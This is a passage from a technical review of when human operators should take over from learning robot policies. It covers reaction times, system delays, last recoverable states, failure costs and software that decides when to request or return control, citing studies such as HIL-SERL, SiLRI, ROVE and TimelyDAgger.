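The shortfall is the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one. G_judge is the same gap for the policy the operator uses as a standard, and G_expert is the gap for the operator's own steering. The operator tolerates an action unless it loses more than δ in value, and ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert or the standard. At γ = 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so doubling δ doubles that term. However, δ measures how bad an action must be to trigger a takeover, not how long the operator waits.

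With a person supervising a real robot, RLIF took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance, and it then succeeded in all 20 test trials. Runs lasted at most five seconds, so the operator had little room to delay taking over.

### HIL-SERL's advice to operators

HIL-SERL bases reward on whether the robot completes the task, so a failed run counts as a failure whether or not anyone intervenes. Takeovers help the robot find success, because a robot that never opens the drawer has no reward to learn from. A version with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting a memory card and 0% at fitting a car dashboard panel. The full system, which started with only 20 to 30 demonstrations, succeeded in every trial of both of these difficult tasks.

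In the HIL-SERL paper, Luo and colleagues advise operators to step in often at first and less as the policy improves. They consider takeovers most important when the policy leads the robot into an unrecoverable or undesirable state, or when the robot is stuck in a poor strategy that it would take a long time to escape without help. In their experience, the policy improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore.

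They also warn against repeatedly using long, infrequent takeovers to finish the task. This can make the value estimates too high, especially early in training, and destabilise learning. A late rescue at the drawer, for example, links the bad grasp to a success that the policy could not have achieved alone. If the operator does this in every run, the robot has few examples of where its own actions would have led.

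HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough* gives more detailed advice for the memory card task. Early in training, the operator lets the robot move roughly at random for 20 to 30 steps, guides the card close to the slot, and lets the robot practise the insertion. The operator also helps it finish often enough that at least a third of episodes earn a reward, because frequent rewards spread through the value estimates faster. Once the policy sometimes succeeds with little or no help, the operator rarely intervenes unless the robot keeps making the same mistake.

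Later still, the operator may take over to cause a mistake, such as dropping a USB connector near the motherboard, and then let the robot practise recovering. The walkthrough recommends this for raising a policy from 97% to 100% success, since mistakes may otherwise be too rare for the robot to practise recovering from them. A policy trained to copy the operator would instead learn to drop the connector.

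The paper warns against long, infrequent takeovers early in training, but its results section reports using them while the policy was immature. Operators could reconcile the two by finishing some early runs so that the robot receives a reward, but more often helping with only part of the task. Neither the paper nor the walkthrough reports an experiment that varied the timing of takeovers.

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, against an average of 49.7% for imitation. For most tasks, the imitation policies used HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a comparable number of takeovers. The comparison is good evidence for learning from reward, but it can't show how HG-DAgger would have done with takeovers timed to suit it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) still used HIL-SERL as a baseline in October 2026. *UniIntervene* (2026) notes that systems like HIL-SERL, although they learn from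 reward, still need frequent human corrections to get robots out of unproductive exploration.

### A timing rule that changes during training

Zhao and colleagues, the developers of SiLRI, turned similar advice into a four-step procedure:

1. Take full control for the first three to five episodes and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot deviates severely, do not take over. Let it explore until the episode times out.
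3. If the same severe deviation happens twice in the same place, take over in the next episode at the earliest point where it began.
4. If the robot fails five episodes in a row, give a full demonstration in the next one.

In the drawer task, the operator would open the drawer themselves for the first few episodes. The first time the robot then drifts left and grabs the end of the handle, the operator would let it continue, even past the last recoverable state. If the robot made the same error in another episode, the operator would take over in the episode after that, as the drift began. By then the operator would know where to look, so they may be able to act closer to step 40 than someone seeing the error for the first time.

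The procedure therefore includes both an early takeover and a wait longer than the late protocol allows. The two failed episodes help an imitation policy only by improving the timing of the correction that follows. A policy that learns from reward also gets about 300 steps showing that the drift doesn't lead to an open drawer.

Zhao and colleagues designed the procedure because they found the timing of takeovers critical for reinforcement learning. Taking over at every minor mistake could make the policy too reliant on help and slow its training. They observed this effect mainly with HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which improves a large pretrained robot policy using reward and some copying. Real robots move slowly and have many possible actions to explore, so frequent guidance leaves the robot less time to discover what its own actions do. Both methods need that experience to estimate values accurately.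 SiLRI and HG-DAgger need less of it because copying already steers them towards the operator's behaviour.

No one has published a test of the procedure against a different timing rule. Zhao and colleagues used it for all the methods they compared, so the evidence for its benefit comes from their observations during training. They also admit that operators can't follow it strictly in practice. Step 2 depends on failed runs doing no serious damage, and the researchers kept the robots inside set boundaries for safety.

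### Combining copying with reward

SiLRI varies how much it copies according to how consistently people act. Its policy π is trained to minimise

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)),

where β(s) is the action predicted from human data for state s, and λ(s) is the weight on copying. Training raises λ when the policy strays further from the human action than the variation in human behaviour allows, and otherwise lowers it. In a cabinet-opening task, λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3. At 0.3, the reward term has a coefficient of 0.77 and the copying term 0.23.

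This could make the method more tolerant of late takeovers. People are likely to agree on how to approach a handle but may disagree on how to escape a bad grasp. SiLRI would then copy the approach closely and rely more on reward during the escape. Zhao and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that human actions varied more in states that required precision.

HG-DAgger, which copies the operator, did better than the reinforcement learning methods in the first ten minutes, but its performance later became unstable. When the robots learned to hang a decorative knot, the reinforcement learning method SiLRI reached a stable 100% success after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more poor takeovers entered its training data. SiLRI also reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

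Learning from failed runs might also reduce the need for human rescues. Zhao and colleagues moved a bin as the robot reached for its lid, to test how well the robot coped. Success fell from 93% to 7% for HG-DAgger, from 93% to 33% for HIL-SERL, and from 100% to 93% for SiLRI, with 15 trials in each condition. On three other tasks with disturbances, however, HIL-SERL did no better than HG-DAgger, so training on failures evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy can recover from them.

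### Skilled and unskilled operators

Operators differ in both when they step in and how well they steer. Zhao and colleagues compared one skilled and one unskilled operator on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps to complete an episode, and the unskilled one needed 125. Each supervised one SiLRI training run and one HG-DAgger run.

SiLRI's success rate, averaged over the two operators, stayed at about 74% between 50 and 60 minutes. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 40%. This suggests that HG-DAgger depends more on the operator's skill, which makes sense because it copies what the operator does.

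The interval is a rough guide at best because there was only one training run per operator and method. The skilled operator was also more familiar with when to intervene, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and steering skill.

### When the first part of a takeover is poor

Even a skilled operator may steer badly just after taking over. In *ROVE*, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls a humanoid robot with their whole body and hands. When the robot seems likely to fail, a supervisor pauses the policy, and the operator tries to match the robot's pose before taking control. The operator often still hesitates or pulls back a hand while getting used to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and treats the recovery as starting only when the operator begins to make steady progress.

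HG-DAgger copied both stages, and its policies did worse than the original demonstration-trained policy on both of the paper's tasks, putting bread in a toaster and erasing a whiteboard. The robot also often moved hesitantly under these policies. On two of three tasks in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, a policy trained on equal parts demonstrations and takeovers also did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

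*ROVE* learns which parts of a recording are worth imitating. Each step has a reward of −1, success adds 0, and an autonomous failure or the end of the adaptation stage adds −500. Suppose the drawer operator takes over at step 125, hesitates until step 145 and finishes at step 245. With the penalty at step 145, the total future reward at step 130 is about −615. With the penalty at the start of the takeover, it would be about −115, and the hesitation would look like part of a good recovery.

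The value estimates also lean towards the better outcomes in the data, so one clumsy rescue doesn't give a recoverable state a low value. The method then labels the 30% of action sequences with the highest estimated advantage as good and trains the policy to favour them. Over three rounds of takeovers and training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster.

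Moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover, with other settings unchanged, lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50%. That is three trials out of 20, so the difference could be chance. *ROVE* argues that placing the penalty slightly too late is safer than placing it too early, because a late penalty loses only a little good recovery data, while an early one rewards hesitation. An earlier takeover wouldn't remove the hesitation, because the operator would still have to adjust to the robot's pose, but it would leave more room for a clumsy first movement.

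## How long an operator can safely wait

The robot keeps moving while the operator reacts and the system transfers control. To save the run, the operator therefore has to begin reacting some time before the last recoverable state:

latest start = last recoverable state − (time to notice + time to decide + transmission delay + time to gain control).

Suppose these take 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. The total delay is 0.8 seconds, so a gripper moving at 5 cm per second travels 4 cm before the operator can change its course. That may be harmless in open space, but a gripper 2 cm from a glass would hit it.

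At the drawer, 0.8 seconds is 16 steps and the last recoverable state is at step 130, so the operator needs a warning sign by step 114. An operator who has control at step 125, as in the earlier examples, must be reacting to something that happened at about step 109.

Step 114 allows only for the operator's average delay, so an operator who reacts to a sign at that step will be too late about half the time. If the delay has a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, reacting to a sign at step 102 leaves room for two standard deviations, and the operator will be too late only about one time in 40. The arm may not have started to pull by step 102, so an operator on the late protocol often has to act on a prediction of failure.

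In the simulated driving tests by Zhu and colleagues, people sometimes ran out of time and took control too late to prevent a crash.

### How quickly people react

The closest measurements come from research on people stopping industrial robots. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), nine men watched a robot arm move repeatedly to a target and back. They had to hit an emergency button if the arm went past the target, which it did on three of the 20 to 30 movements in each trial.

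| Arm speed | Approximate reaction time | Distance past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | About 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

People reacted sooner to a faster arm because the error was easier to see, but the arm still travelled further before they did. A slow drift, like the one at the drawer, is probably harder to notice than a lurch.

These times are close to a best case, since the participants had practised and knew exactly which error to look for. Helander and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which people pressed a button to raise an arm, but the arm moved towards them. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to press stop, and a reaction two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds. At 5 cm per second, the arm would travel 2.7 cm during the average reaction and 7.1 cm during the slower one.

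Part of the delay is the time needed to reach the control. Helander and colleagues estimate it with Fitts' law, a standard formula for how long it takes to move a hand to a target:

time = k · log₂(D/S + 0.5),

where D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size, and k is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. Reaching a 5 cm button from 30 cm away takes 0.19 to 0.32 seconds. An operator who already has a finger on the trigger saves most of that time.

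Working conditions also affect how long an operator can safely wait. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) measured how far a robot moved unexpectedly before nine students and industrial workers responded. The robot moved further when they had a more demanding task to do at the same time, when the light was dim, and when the motion began at the edge of their vision. Someone supervising several robots may have to divide their attention and catch errors at the edge of their vision.

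People who haven't been asked to supervise a robot can take much longer to react. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, users took an average of 18.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. In one error, a robot dropped a coffee capsule, mimed putting it in the machine, and then brewed plain water. Users' reactions became more explicit as the consequences of an error unfolded. These times cover any reaction, including speech, so they poorly estimate how long an assigned operator would take to gain control.

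### Delay in the system

The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, breaks down the machine's share of the delay as

total = command transmission + processing + slowest required body part + video.

If the arm responds in 80 milliseconds but the gripper takes 150, a task that needs both has to wait for the gripper. Software can also add delay. Some filters that smooth the operator's movements take less than 0.01 milliseconds to run but make the robot's motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds. The Maniformer team therefore recommends measuring the time from a command to the robot's movement.

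Video delay uses up part of the time before a takeover and also slows the rescue. If the picture is 0.2 seconds old, an operator watching the drawer at step 114 sees step 110. The Maniformer team asked operators to move a simulated robot hand to a 2 cm target, with ten trials per condition. Adding 0.2 seconds of delay raised the average time from about 13 to 26 seconds, and adding 0.8 seconds raised it to about 62. Operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up, and then moved back.

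Delays of this size are common in remote operation. *Towards Massive Interaction with Generalist Robotics* (2024) reviewed systems that people control through virtual or augmented reality. Only 28% of the studies analysed their delay, and most of the delays below half a second were between 200 and 400 milliseconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot remotely slowed down significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds.

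Over long distances, the communication delay alone can take up all the time an operator could safely wait. *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays* reports a delay of at least half a second in low Earth orbit and normally 5 to 10 seconds for Earth-orbit applications. A gripper moving at 5 cm per second travels 25 to 50 cm during a delay of 5 to 10 seconds, so a late takeover is impractical unless the robot can stop itself.

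### Stopping the robot first

Gaining control of a robot can take much longer than pressing a stop button. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) timed this for a bolt-tightening arm. After the arm stopped, an experienced operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to gain control through a hand-held device whose orientation had to match the tool's. If the arm had kept moving at 5 cm per second, it would have travelled 15 to 50 cm in that time.

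The seconds an operator spent lining up the controls did not count against the time budget, because the robot was already stationary. The operator only had to stop it before the last recoverable state. At the drawer, an operator could pause the robot at step 110 and take ten seconds to line up the controls without making the grasp any worse.

Pausing the robot works only if the situation also stops changing. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied an arm that carries an object on a flat tray at maximum speed. If the object has begun to slide, it may fall even after an emergency stop. To find the last moment when a stop would work, they replayed failed runs in simulation and on a real robot, stopping the arm at different times. If stopping halfway to the drop saved the object, they tried three-quarters of the way. If that failed, they tried a point in between, and they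 kept narrowing the range until they found the exact step.

In one real run, the object fell after about 0.86 seconds. An operator with a total delay of 0.8 seconds would have had to react to something that happened in the first 0.06 seconds, so neither protocol could have worked. When software slowed the arm as the estimated risk rose, the arm finished in 1.3 seconds instead of the planned 1.2. Running slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

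### Finding the last recoverable state

An operator can't see the last recoverable state during a run, but a simulator can locate it afterwards. *RESCUE* did this for two policies on household-style manipulation tasks:

1. Run the policy and save the complete state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Restore each saved state and let the robot try to finish several times, with small random disturbances to its arm movements.
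3. Estimate the chance of success from those attempts, deliberately leaning towards a low figure because there are so few.
4. Take the latest saved state whose estimated chance is at least 50%.

The procedure made 16 attempts from each state near the cutoff, and about ten had to succeed. It tested two kinds of help. In one, the policy continued. In the other, a script stopped the arm, opened the gripper if it was closed, and backed the arm away before the policy resumed. The table shows the results for one policy's 66 failures in runs of up to 220 steps.

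| Available help | Failures with a recoverable state | Median last recoverable state |
|---|---|---|
| The policy continues | 14 | Step 44 |
| Scripted recovery, then the policy | 33 | Step 64 |
| Either | 34 | Step 64 |

In 52 of the 66 failures, the policy did not meet the criterion from any saved state when it continued on its own. The robot may have been unable to do the task from the start, in which case waiting for it to recover would have been pointless. Thirteen failures had a recoverable state with both kinds of help, and in those, the last recoverable state came a median of 40 steps later with the script.

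A skilled person may have longer still, because they can choose a new grasp or push an object back within reach. Some of the 32 failures that neither kind of help could save might have been easy for a person to fix, but *RESCUE* did not test human operators. Help can also shorten the time in which recovery is possible. With the other policy, the median last recoverable state was step 90 when the policy continued and step 70 when the script stepped in.

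The last recoverable state may not look unusual. In the 14 failures that the first policy could have escaped by itself, this state came a median of 7 steps after the first attempt to grasp an object. When the robot later dropped an object, it came a median of 34 steps before the drop, or 1.7 seconds at 20 steps a second. An operator who waits for a drop may therefore have to do more of the task, because simply handing control back may no longer work.

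A failure can also become recoverable again. In 8 of 20 failures that *RESCUE* examined more closely, the scripted recovery's chance of success did not simply decline over time. For example, a robot holding a cup beyond the edge of a table can't safely let go, but it can once the cup is back over the table. A late operator might sometimes do better to wait a moment longer, if they can recognise the opportunity.

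Part of the limit on waiting came from the 220-step cap on each run. Every failure was a run that reached the cap without finishing, so some states may have counted as unrecoverable only because too little time was left. For the second policy, a fresh time allowance after the restart moved the last recoverable state later by a median of 30 steps, across the 27 failures that had a recoverable state both with and without the fresh allowance. An operator working without a deadline could therefore have more time than these figures suggest. On real hardware, the operator could have less, because the simulations did not include damage.

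### When the takeover loosens the grasp

The takeover can itself cause a failure. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots with many-jointed hands that copy the operator's finger positions. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, switching control directly to the operator sends the robot a command to open its hand. The paper calls this a gesture jump.

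Their remedy is to copy how far the operator's fingers have moved since the takeover. In simplified form,

robot position = robot position at takeover + change in the operator's position since takeover.

Suppose the robot's thumb and finger are 2 cm apart and the operator's are 8 cm apart. Switching directly to the operator's control opens the robot's grip to 8 cm. With the new method, the grip stays at 2 cm, and closes to 1 cm if the operator's fingers move 1 cm closer together. The full system also adjusts the robot's fingers so that they can still pinch and don't collide.

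Li, Huang and colleagues tested takeovers while the robot held a drill or a bread clip. Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. The new method reduced the sudden change in the hand command by 99.8% with the bread clip, and the grasp stayed stable in nearly every trial.

Every trial began with a stable grasp. A jump that can dislodge a firmly held drill would probably be more dangerous if the drill were already slipping, but nobody measured that. This situation is more likely in a late takeover, because the robot has often made contact by then. At step 65 of the drawer run, the open gripper is in front of the handle and has nothing to drop. By step 125 it is holding the handle, and although opening the fingers is the right correction there, the same jump would drop a glass. With a poorly matched controller, the last recoverable state for a glass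 may therefore come much earlier than the robot's movements suggest.

The operator also has to be able to use the hand after the takeover, and one who takes over at the last second has no time to get used to it. In a separate test that began with the operator in control, people picking up small parts needed one retry in ten trials with the new method and eight with direct control. But they managed to pull a drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials with the new method, compared with all ten with direct control. Li, Huang and colleagues attribute this to a slightly different finger mapping that sometimes took a moment to get used to.

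### What a failure costs

In many laboratory tasks, a failed run requires only a reset. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, for example, the simulated robot got stuck in a tunnel or failed to enter one. The more experienced users took over later, which risked some exploration time but no equipment.

Cheap failures favour patience. *RESCUE* calculated how often a failure detector could stop successful runs by mistake before it cost more than never stopping any. The break-even rate is

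f = [p / (1 − p)] × saving per failure stopped / cost per false alarm,

where p is the share of runs that fail. For one policy p was 13.7%. Stopping a failure immediately saved the time of the failed run, worth about 0.23 of a reset. Stopping a good run cost about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The result is 0.159 × 0.23 / 1.24, or about 3%. Even a perfect detector of failures could therefore interrupt only about 3% of the successful runs before it became a net loss.

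The calculation covers stopping and resetting the robot but not the value of training data. A takeover may be less disruptive than a reset, and it also provides data for training the policy, so operators can tolerate more false alarms. Still, waiting to see whether the robot recovers is reasonable if it usually succeeds and its failures do no harm.

The early protocol is favoured when failures cause damage. Suppose each failure also breaks a part worth ten resets. Stopping a failure then saves about 10.2 resets, while a false alarm loses about 2.8 because the replacement run might also break a part. The break-even rate rises to about 57%, so an operator should accept many unnecessary takeovers to prevent one failure.

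Hardware can also break before the task looks unrecoverable. A jammed drawer may strain a motor while the camera image hardly changes, so a force limit can give a better warning than the camera. In the bolting system from Pagliara and colleagues, the robot stops automatically when the force exceeds a safety threshold. A robot that yields on contact may also give the operator more time. When the Maniformer team had an experienced operator open a door by remote control, the peak force was 120.5 newtons with stiff position control and 34.6 newtons with a controller that yielded. Developers who want late takeovers can use force limits and yielding controllers to reduce the damage when an operator waits too long, but these won't help if an object falls out of reach.

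An instruction to wait until the last moment is hard to justify where failure could injure someone. Research from the 1980s on stopping robots shows how little room there can be, since a worker programming an arm might have their face 20 to 30 cm from it. If the worker had a slow reaction time of 1.42 seconds, the arm would move 35.5 cm at the American standard's limit of 25 cm per second, and about 20 cm at the 14 cm per second recommended in Japan. Beauchamp suggested a limit of 17 cm per second for work near robots without a switch that stops the arm when the worker lets go.

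Helander and colleagues also warned that pressure to keep a production line moving could make workers too reluctant to press stop. Telling operators to delay takeover to get better training data could have the same effect.

Handovers need particular care in surgery because the patient can't be reset. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover. The system has to recognise the problem, call the surgeon as soon as possible and give up control safely, yet researchers rarely assess how well surgical systems do this. Developers who need rescue data for such tasks can stage the failures in simulation or on a model, where a late takeover does no harm.

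## Whether operators can follow a timing instruction, and when software decides

An operator can follow a timing instruction only if they can recognise the specified moment. People supervising robots seem to respond mostly to a lack of progress, which doesn't match either protocol, because a robot can drift off course while still making progress and can stall long before failure becomes irreversible.

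### Takeovers when progress stalls

*Q-OIL* had eight people supervise simulated robots on three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. It also trained a reference policy for each task and a value function, V*, that estimates how close a state is to success.

They used these to test two explanations of when people take over. If operators react to bad actions, the robot's actions should have fallen further short of the best available ones at takeovers than at other times, but there was almost no difference. If operators react to a lack of progress, V* should have risen less in the steps before a takeover than elsewhere, and it did for every participant.

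By this account, operators are less likely to take over when a gripper drifts left while still approaching the handle than when it stops in front of the handle. But the researchers had told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the result may show only that people can follow an instruction about progress. They might also follow one about deviation.

Other studies suggest that people use the same cues when supervising robots that explore. Novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* mentioned stalling, nearby obstacles and repeated visits to the same area. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) relied on the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to places it had already been.

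*Q-OIL* turned its finding into a rule that makes a takeover more likely when recent progress falls below a threshold. It tested the rule on human data that had not been used to set the threshold.

| Rule for predicting takeovers | Predicted takeovers that were correct | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Too little recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
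| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule predicted takeovers best, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong, so when people take over evidently depends on much more than recent progress.

The operators' corrections often failed to improve on the robot's actions, and they were also slow. In 83% of expert segments, the robot approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it moved further away. By the study's estimate, corrections were also less efficient than the operators' ordinary demonstrations, perhaps because the corrections began from more awkward positions.

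A simulated expert's takeover rule can also affect how training methods rank. Ranked by final success, six methods came out in the same order under the progress rule as with four human supervisors, while the poor-action rule favoured HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues also used HG-DAgger in their humanoid experiment. Their simulated expert reacted to accumulated disagreement, which is closer to how people behave, but human takeovers might still have given different results.

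### Corrections near the end of a run

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed a much larger experiment in which 120 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a hole of the matching colour. Participants could push the gripper by hand whenever they liked. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that its successes would earn them a bonus. The robot actually followed pre-planned paths, some of which led slightly off target or to the wrong colour, and everyone received the full bonus.

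The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. Many people waited to correct the robot until it had almost finished. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald defined their earliest group as corrections made in the first 70% of the path. They did not use an earlier cut-off because such corrections made up only 6.5% of the data.

Nobody asked people to take over early, so this doesn't show that they can't. A path that ends beside the hole may also look correct until the gripper is close to the board, and waiting did little harm because the person could still push the block into place.

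To find out what prompted the corrections, the researchers trained a model to predict their timing from seven features of the robot's motion. They then removed one feature at a time and measured how well the model still predicted corrections. The table shows the five features with the clearest effects. The percentages show how far along the path a correction could occur and still be included.

| Feature | Effect of removing it |
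|---|---|
| How much the latest movement lengthened the whole route | Worse predictions at 80%, 90% and 100% |
| Whether the robot was heading straight for the goal | Worse at 80% and 90% |
| Whether it was moving as a smooth, natural path would | Worse at 80% |
| Whether its direction of motion stayed consistent | Worse at 100% |
| Distance left to the goal | Better at 70%, 80% and 90% |

No single feature made a drastic difference, but people seem to have responded more to how the robot was moving than to how far it had left to go. This is compatible with *Q-OIL*, because a movement that lengthens the route also does little to bring the robot closer to finishing.

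An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), found that people corrected a more competent robot 6% to 8% sooner, and for smaller errors. Zhu and colleagues expected the opposite, because operators who trust an improving policy may give it more time to recover. Both could happen, since a small error stands out more when a robot usually performs well, but operators may become more patient after long experience with it.

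In the study of operator expertise, the type of scenario affected takeover timing more than the user's experience did. The same instruction could therefore produce early takeovers on one task and late ones on another, or different timing as the policy improves.

### A takeover as a judgement

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a takeover as a comparison between what the operator would do and what they expect the robot to do. The operator has to predict the robot's action, because they decide before seeing it. In slightly simplified form,

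P(takeover) = Φ(value of the operator's action − expected value of the robot's action − c),

where c is the effort of stepping in and Φ converts the result into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%.

Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose the operator's own action is worth 5 and c is 2. If the jar is glass, the operator might expect the robot's action to be worth only 2, because the jar could break. The result is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, which gives an 84% chance of a takeover. With a plastic jar, the robot's action might be worth 4, and the chance falls to 16%. If stepping in takes more effort, so that c is 3, the chance for the glass jar falls to 50%.

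The early protocol is like setting a low c. The late protocol is harder to represent because the model uses only the current state and doesn't estimate how long the operator can safely wait. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model doesn't capture people who wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. In the *Q-OIL* data, people also seem to judge a stretch of behaviour rather than a single moment.

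In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. The participants first watched three runs, so they had some idea of what the robot could do. They received no instruction on how often to intervene, and their intervention rate was about 30% to 40%.

MILE also uses the model for training. If the operator doesn't take over, MILE treats this as evidence that the robot's action was acceptable. When one person supervised a real robot fitting a block through a matching hole, the policy reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each.

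An operator following the late protocol would undermine that assumption, as they would with EIL, because training would treat the drift they allowed as acceptable.

### The delay people were told to allow

Operators can also miss the timing they are aiming for. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the target lateness levels instead of the ones operators reported, the highway car travelled 24% less far (706 units, down from 928).

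If operators had always hit their targets, the target and reported labels would have been the same. They differed enough to affect training, but the gap between the policies does not show how often operators missed or whether they were usually early or late. The reported levels are the operators' own judgements, and nobody checked them against the recordings. Still, training on the reported levels produced a better policy, so they were probably more accurate than the targets.

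Operators can't follow SiLRI's timing procedure strictly either. For consistency, Zhao and colleagues had the same person supervise all the online training. Using one supervisor makes comparisons between learning methods fairer, but it doesn't show whether a second person would apply the procedure the same way.

A study that assigned people to the early and late protocols would therefore need to record when each takeover happened. Otherwise, a small difference between the trained policies could mean either that timing hardly matters or that both groups took over at about the same time. An instruction based on something visible, such as the fingers touching the handle, might be easier to follow than one that requires judging whether failure is irreversible.

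### Software that adjusts when it asks

Software can help with timing while leaving the decision to the operator. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a learned policy decided when to alert a person who was also sorting objects. Its alerts led to successful help more often than the comparison method's, and the robot made more progress per alert. Participants found the alerts most useful when they were focused on sorting. They still had to work out what was wrong and how to fix it.

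TimelyDAgger makes the takeover decision itself. It monitors the signals that pass from the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions to the part that generates actions. From the original demonstrations, it learns the main ways in which these signals normally vary. The robot's score at any moment is the part of the current signal that this normal variation can't account for:

score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖,

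where z is the current signal, μ is its average in the demonstrations, and P keeps only the main directions of variation. If the score exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over and finishes the task.

The developers set the first threshold using successful runs in familiar conditions. They record each run's highest score and choose a threshold that only a small share of the runs exceed. If that share is 5%, one successful run in 20 would have triggered an unnecessary request.

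The software then adjusts the threshold after each takeover, based on how the expert's first few actions compare with the robot's last motion and with what the policy would have done in the same states.

| Expert's first actions | y | Next request |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly reverse the robot's last motion | +1 | Earlier |
| Match the policy's predictions, with no clear reversal | −1 | Later |
| Neither | 0 | Same threshold |

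The new threshold is

γ_new = γ · e^(−βy),

where γ is the current threshold and β sets the size of the change.

Suppose the threshold γ is 10 and β is 0.1. In the drawer run, let the score be 5 at step 40 and rise by 0.1 per step, so the software requests help at about step 90. If the expert begins by backing the gripper away, y is +1 and the threshold falls to 10 × e^(−0.1), or about 9.05. In an identical run, the software would then request help at about step 81. If the expert had instead moved as the policy would have, the threshold would have risen to about 11.05 and the request would have come at about step 101. Actual timing is slightly coarser because the robot completes a short block of actions between checks.

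One reversal and one agreement cancel out, so over many takeovers the threshold should settle where the two are about equally common. Most takeovers should then happen after the policy starts to need help but before there is much to undo, which is close to the early protocol.

The rule has some limitations. A stalled robot has no recent motion for the expert to reverse, so a late takeover after a stall may not lower the threshold. Runs without a takeover don't change the threshold, even if they fail, so if it starts too high for the software to ever trigger a takeover request, it will stay that high. The same threshold also applies throughout the task, although the expert may need to take over sooner when the gripper is near a fragile object than when it is in open space.

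Zhao and colleagues compared the changing threshold with a fixed one on two simulated tasks, stacking cubes and opening a drawer to retrieve an object. With the same number of expert actions, the changing threshold gave a higher supervision ratio and a higher success rate on both tasks.

In their real-robot cable trial, the robot also had to pick up the cable and pass it between grippers before plugging it in. The original policy had learned with the board in one place, and the researchers moved the board to two new positions. In the selected trials they report, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate at both positions, followed by human-gated takeovers and then full demonstrations.

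In most of the simulations, by contrast, late takeovers did worse than full demonstrations. The difference may come from where the difficult step falls in the task. With the cable, the policy mainly needed help with the final insertion. Full demonstrations used much of their budget on pickup and handover, while even a late takeover could use more of its actions on the connector.

TimelyDAgger frees the operator from deciding when to step in, but they still have to be available at short notice and complete the rest of the task.

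### Software that hands control back

AutoIntervene's software also chooses when to return control to the robot, to avoid the overly long expert segments that Tang and Zhi warn about. Their training method draws a third of its examples from new takeovers and the rest from older data. If half of each new expert segment is unnecessary, useful corrections make up only a sixth of the training examples.

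AutoIntervene stores camera images and actions from the runs used to train the policy. Five times a second, it finds stored images that resemble the current view and compares their actions with those the policy proposes. The check fails if either the images or the actions don't match well enough. If two checks in a row fail, the software transfers control to the operator.

While the operator steers, the policy keeps making predictions without moving the robot. The software returns control to the policy after two good matches in a row. It uses different thresholds for giving control to the operator and for returning it to the policy, so a small change in the scores is less likely to send control straight back to the operator.

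After two rounds of training on seven tasks, policies trained with AutoIntervene succeeded in 80.0% of trials, compared with 68.6% when operators made both decisions themselves. Average operator time was also lower, at 123 seconds per task compared with 180. AutoIntervene did better on five tasks, and on each of the other two it had one fewer success in 25 trials.

Shorter segments probably account for only part of this. On a task of packing a towel into a box, AutoIntervene used more operator time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) but had a higher success rate (84% against 60%). The software also chose different moments for takeover, and no experiment automated only the return of control.

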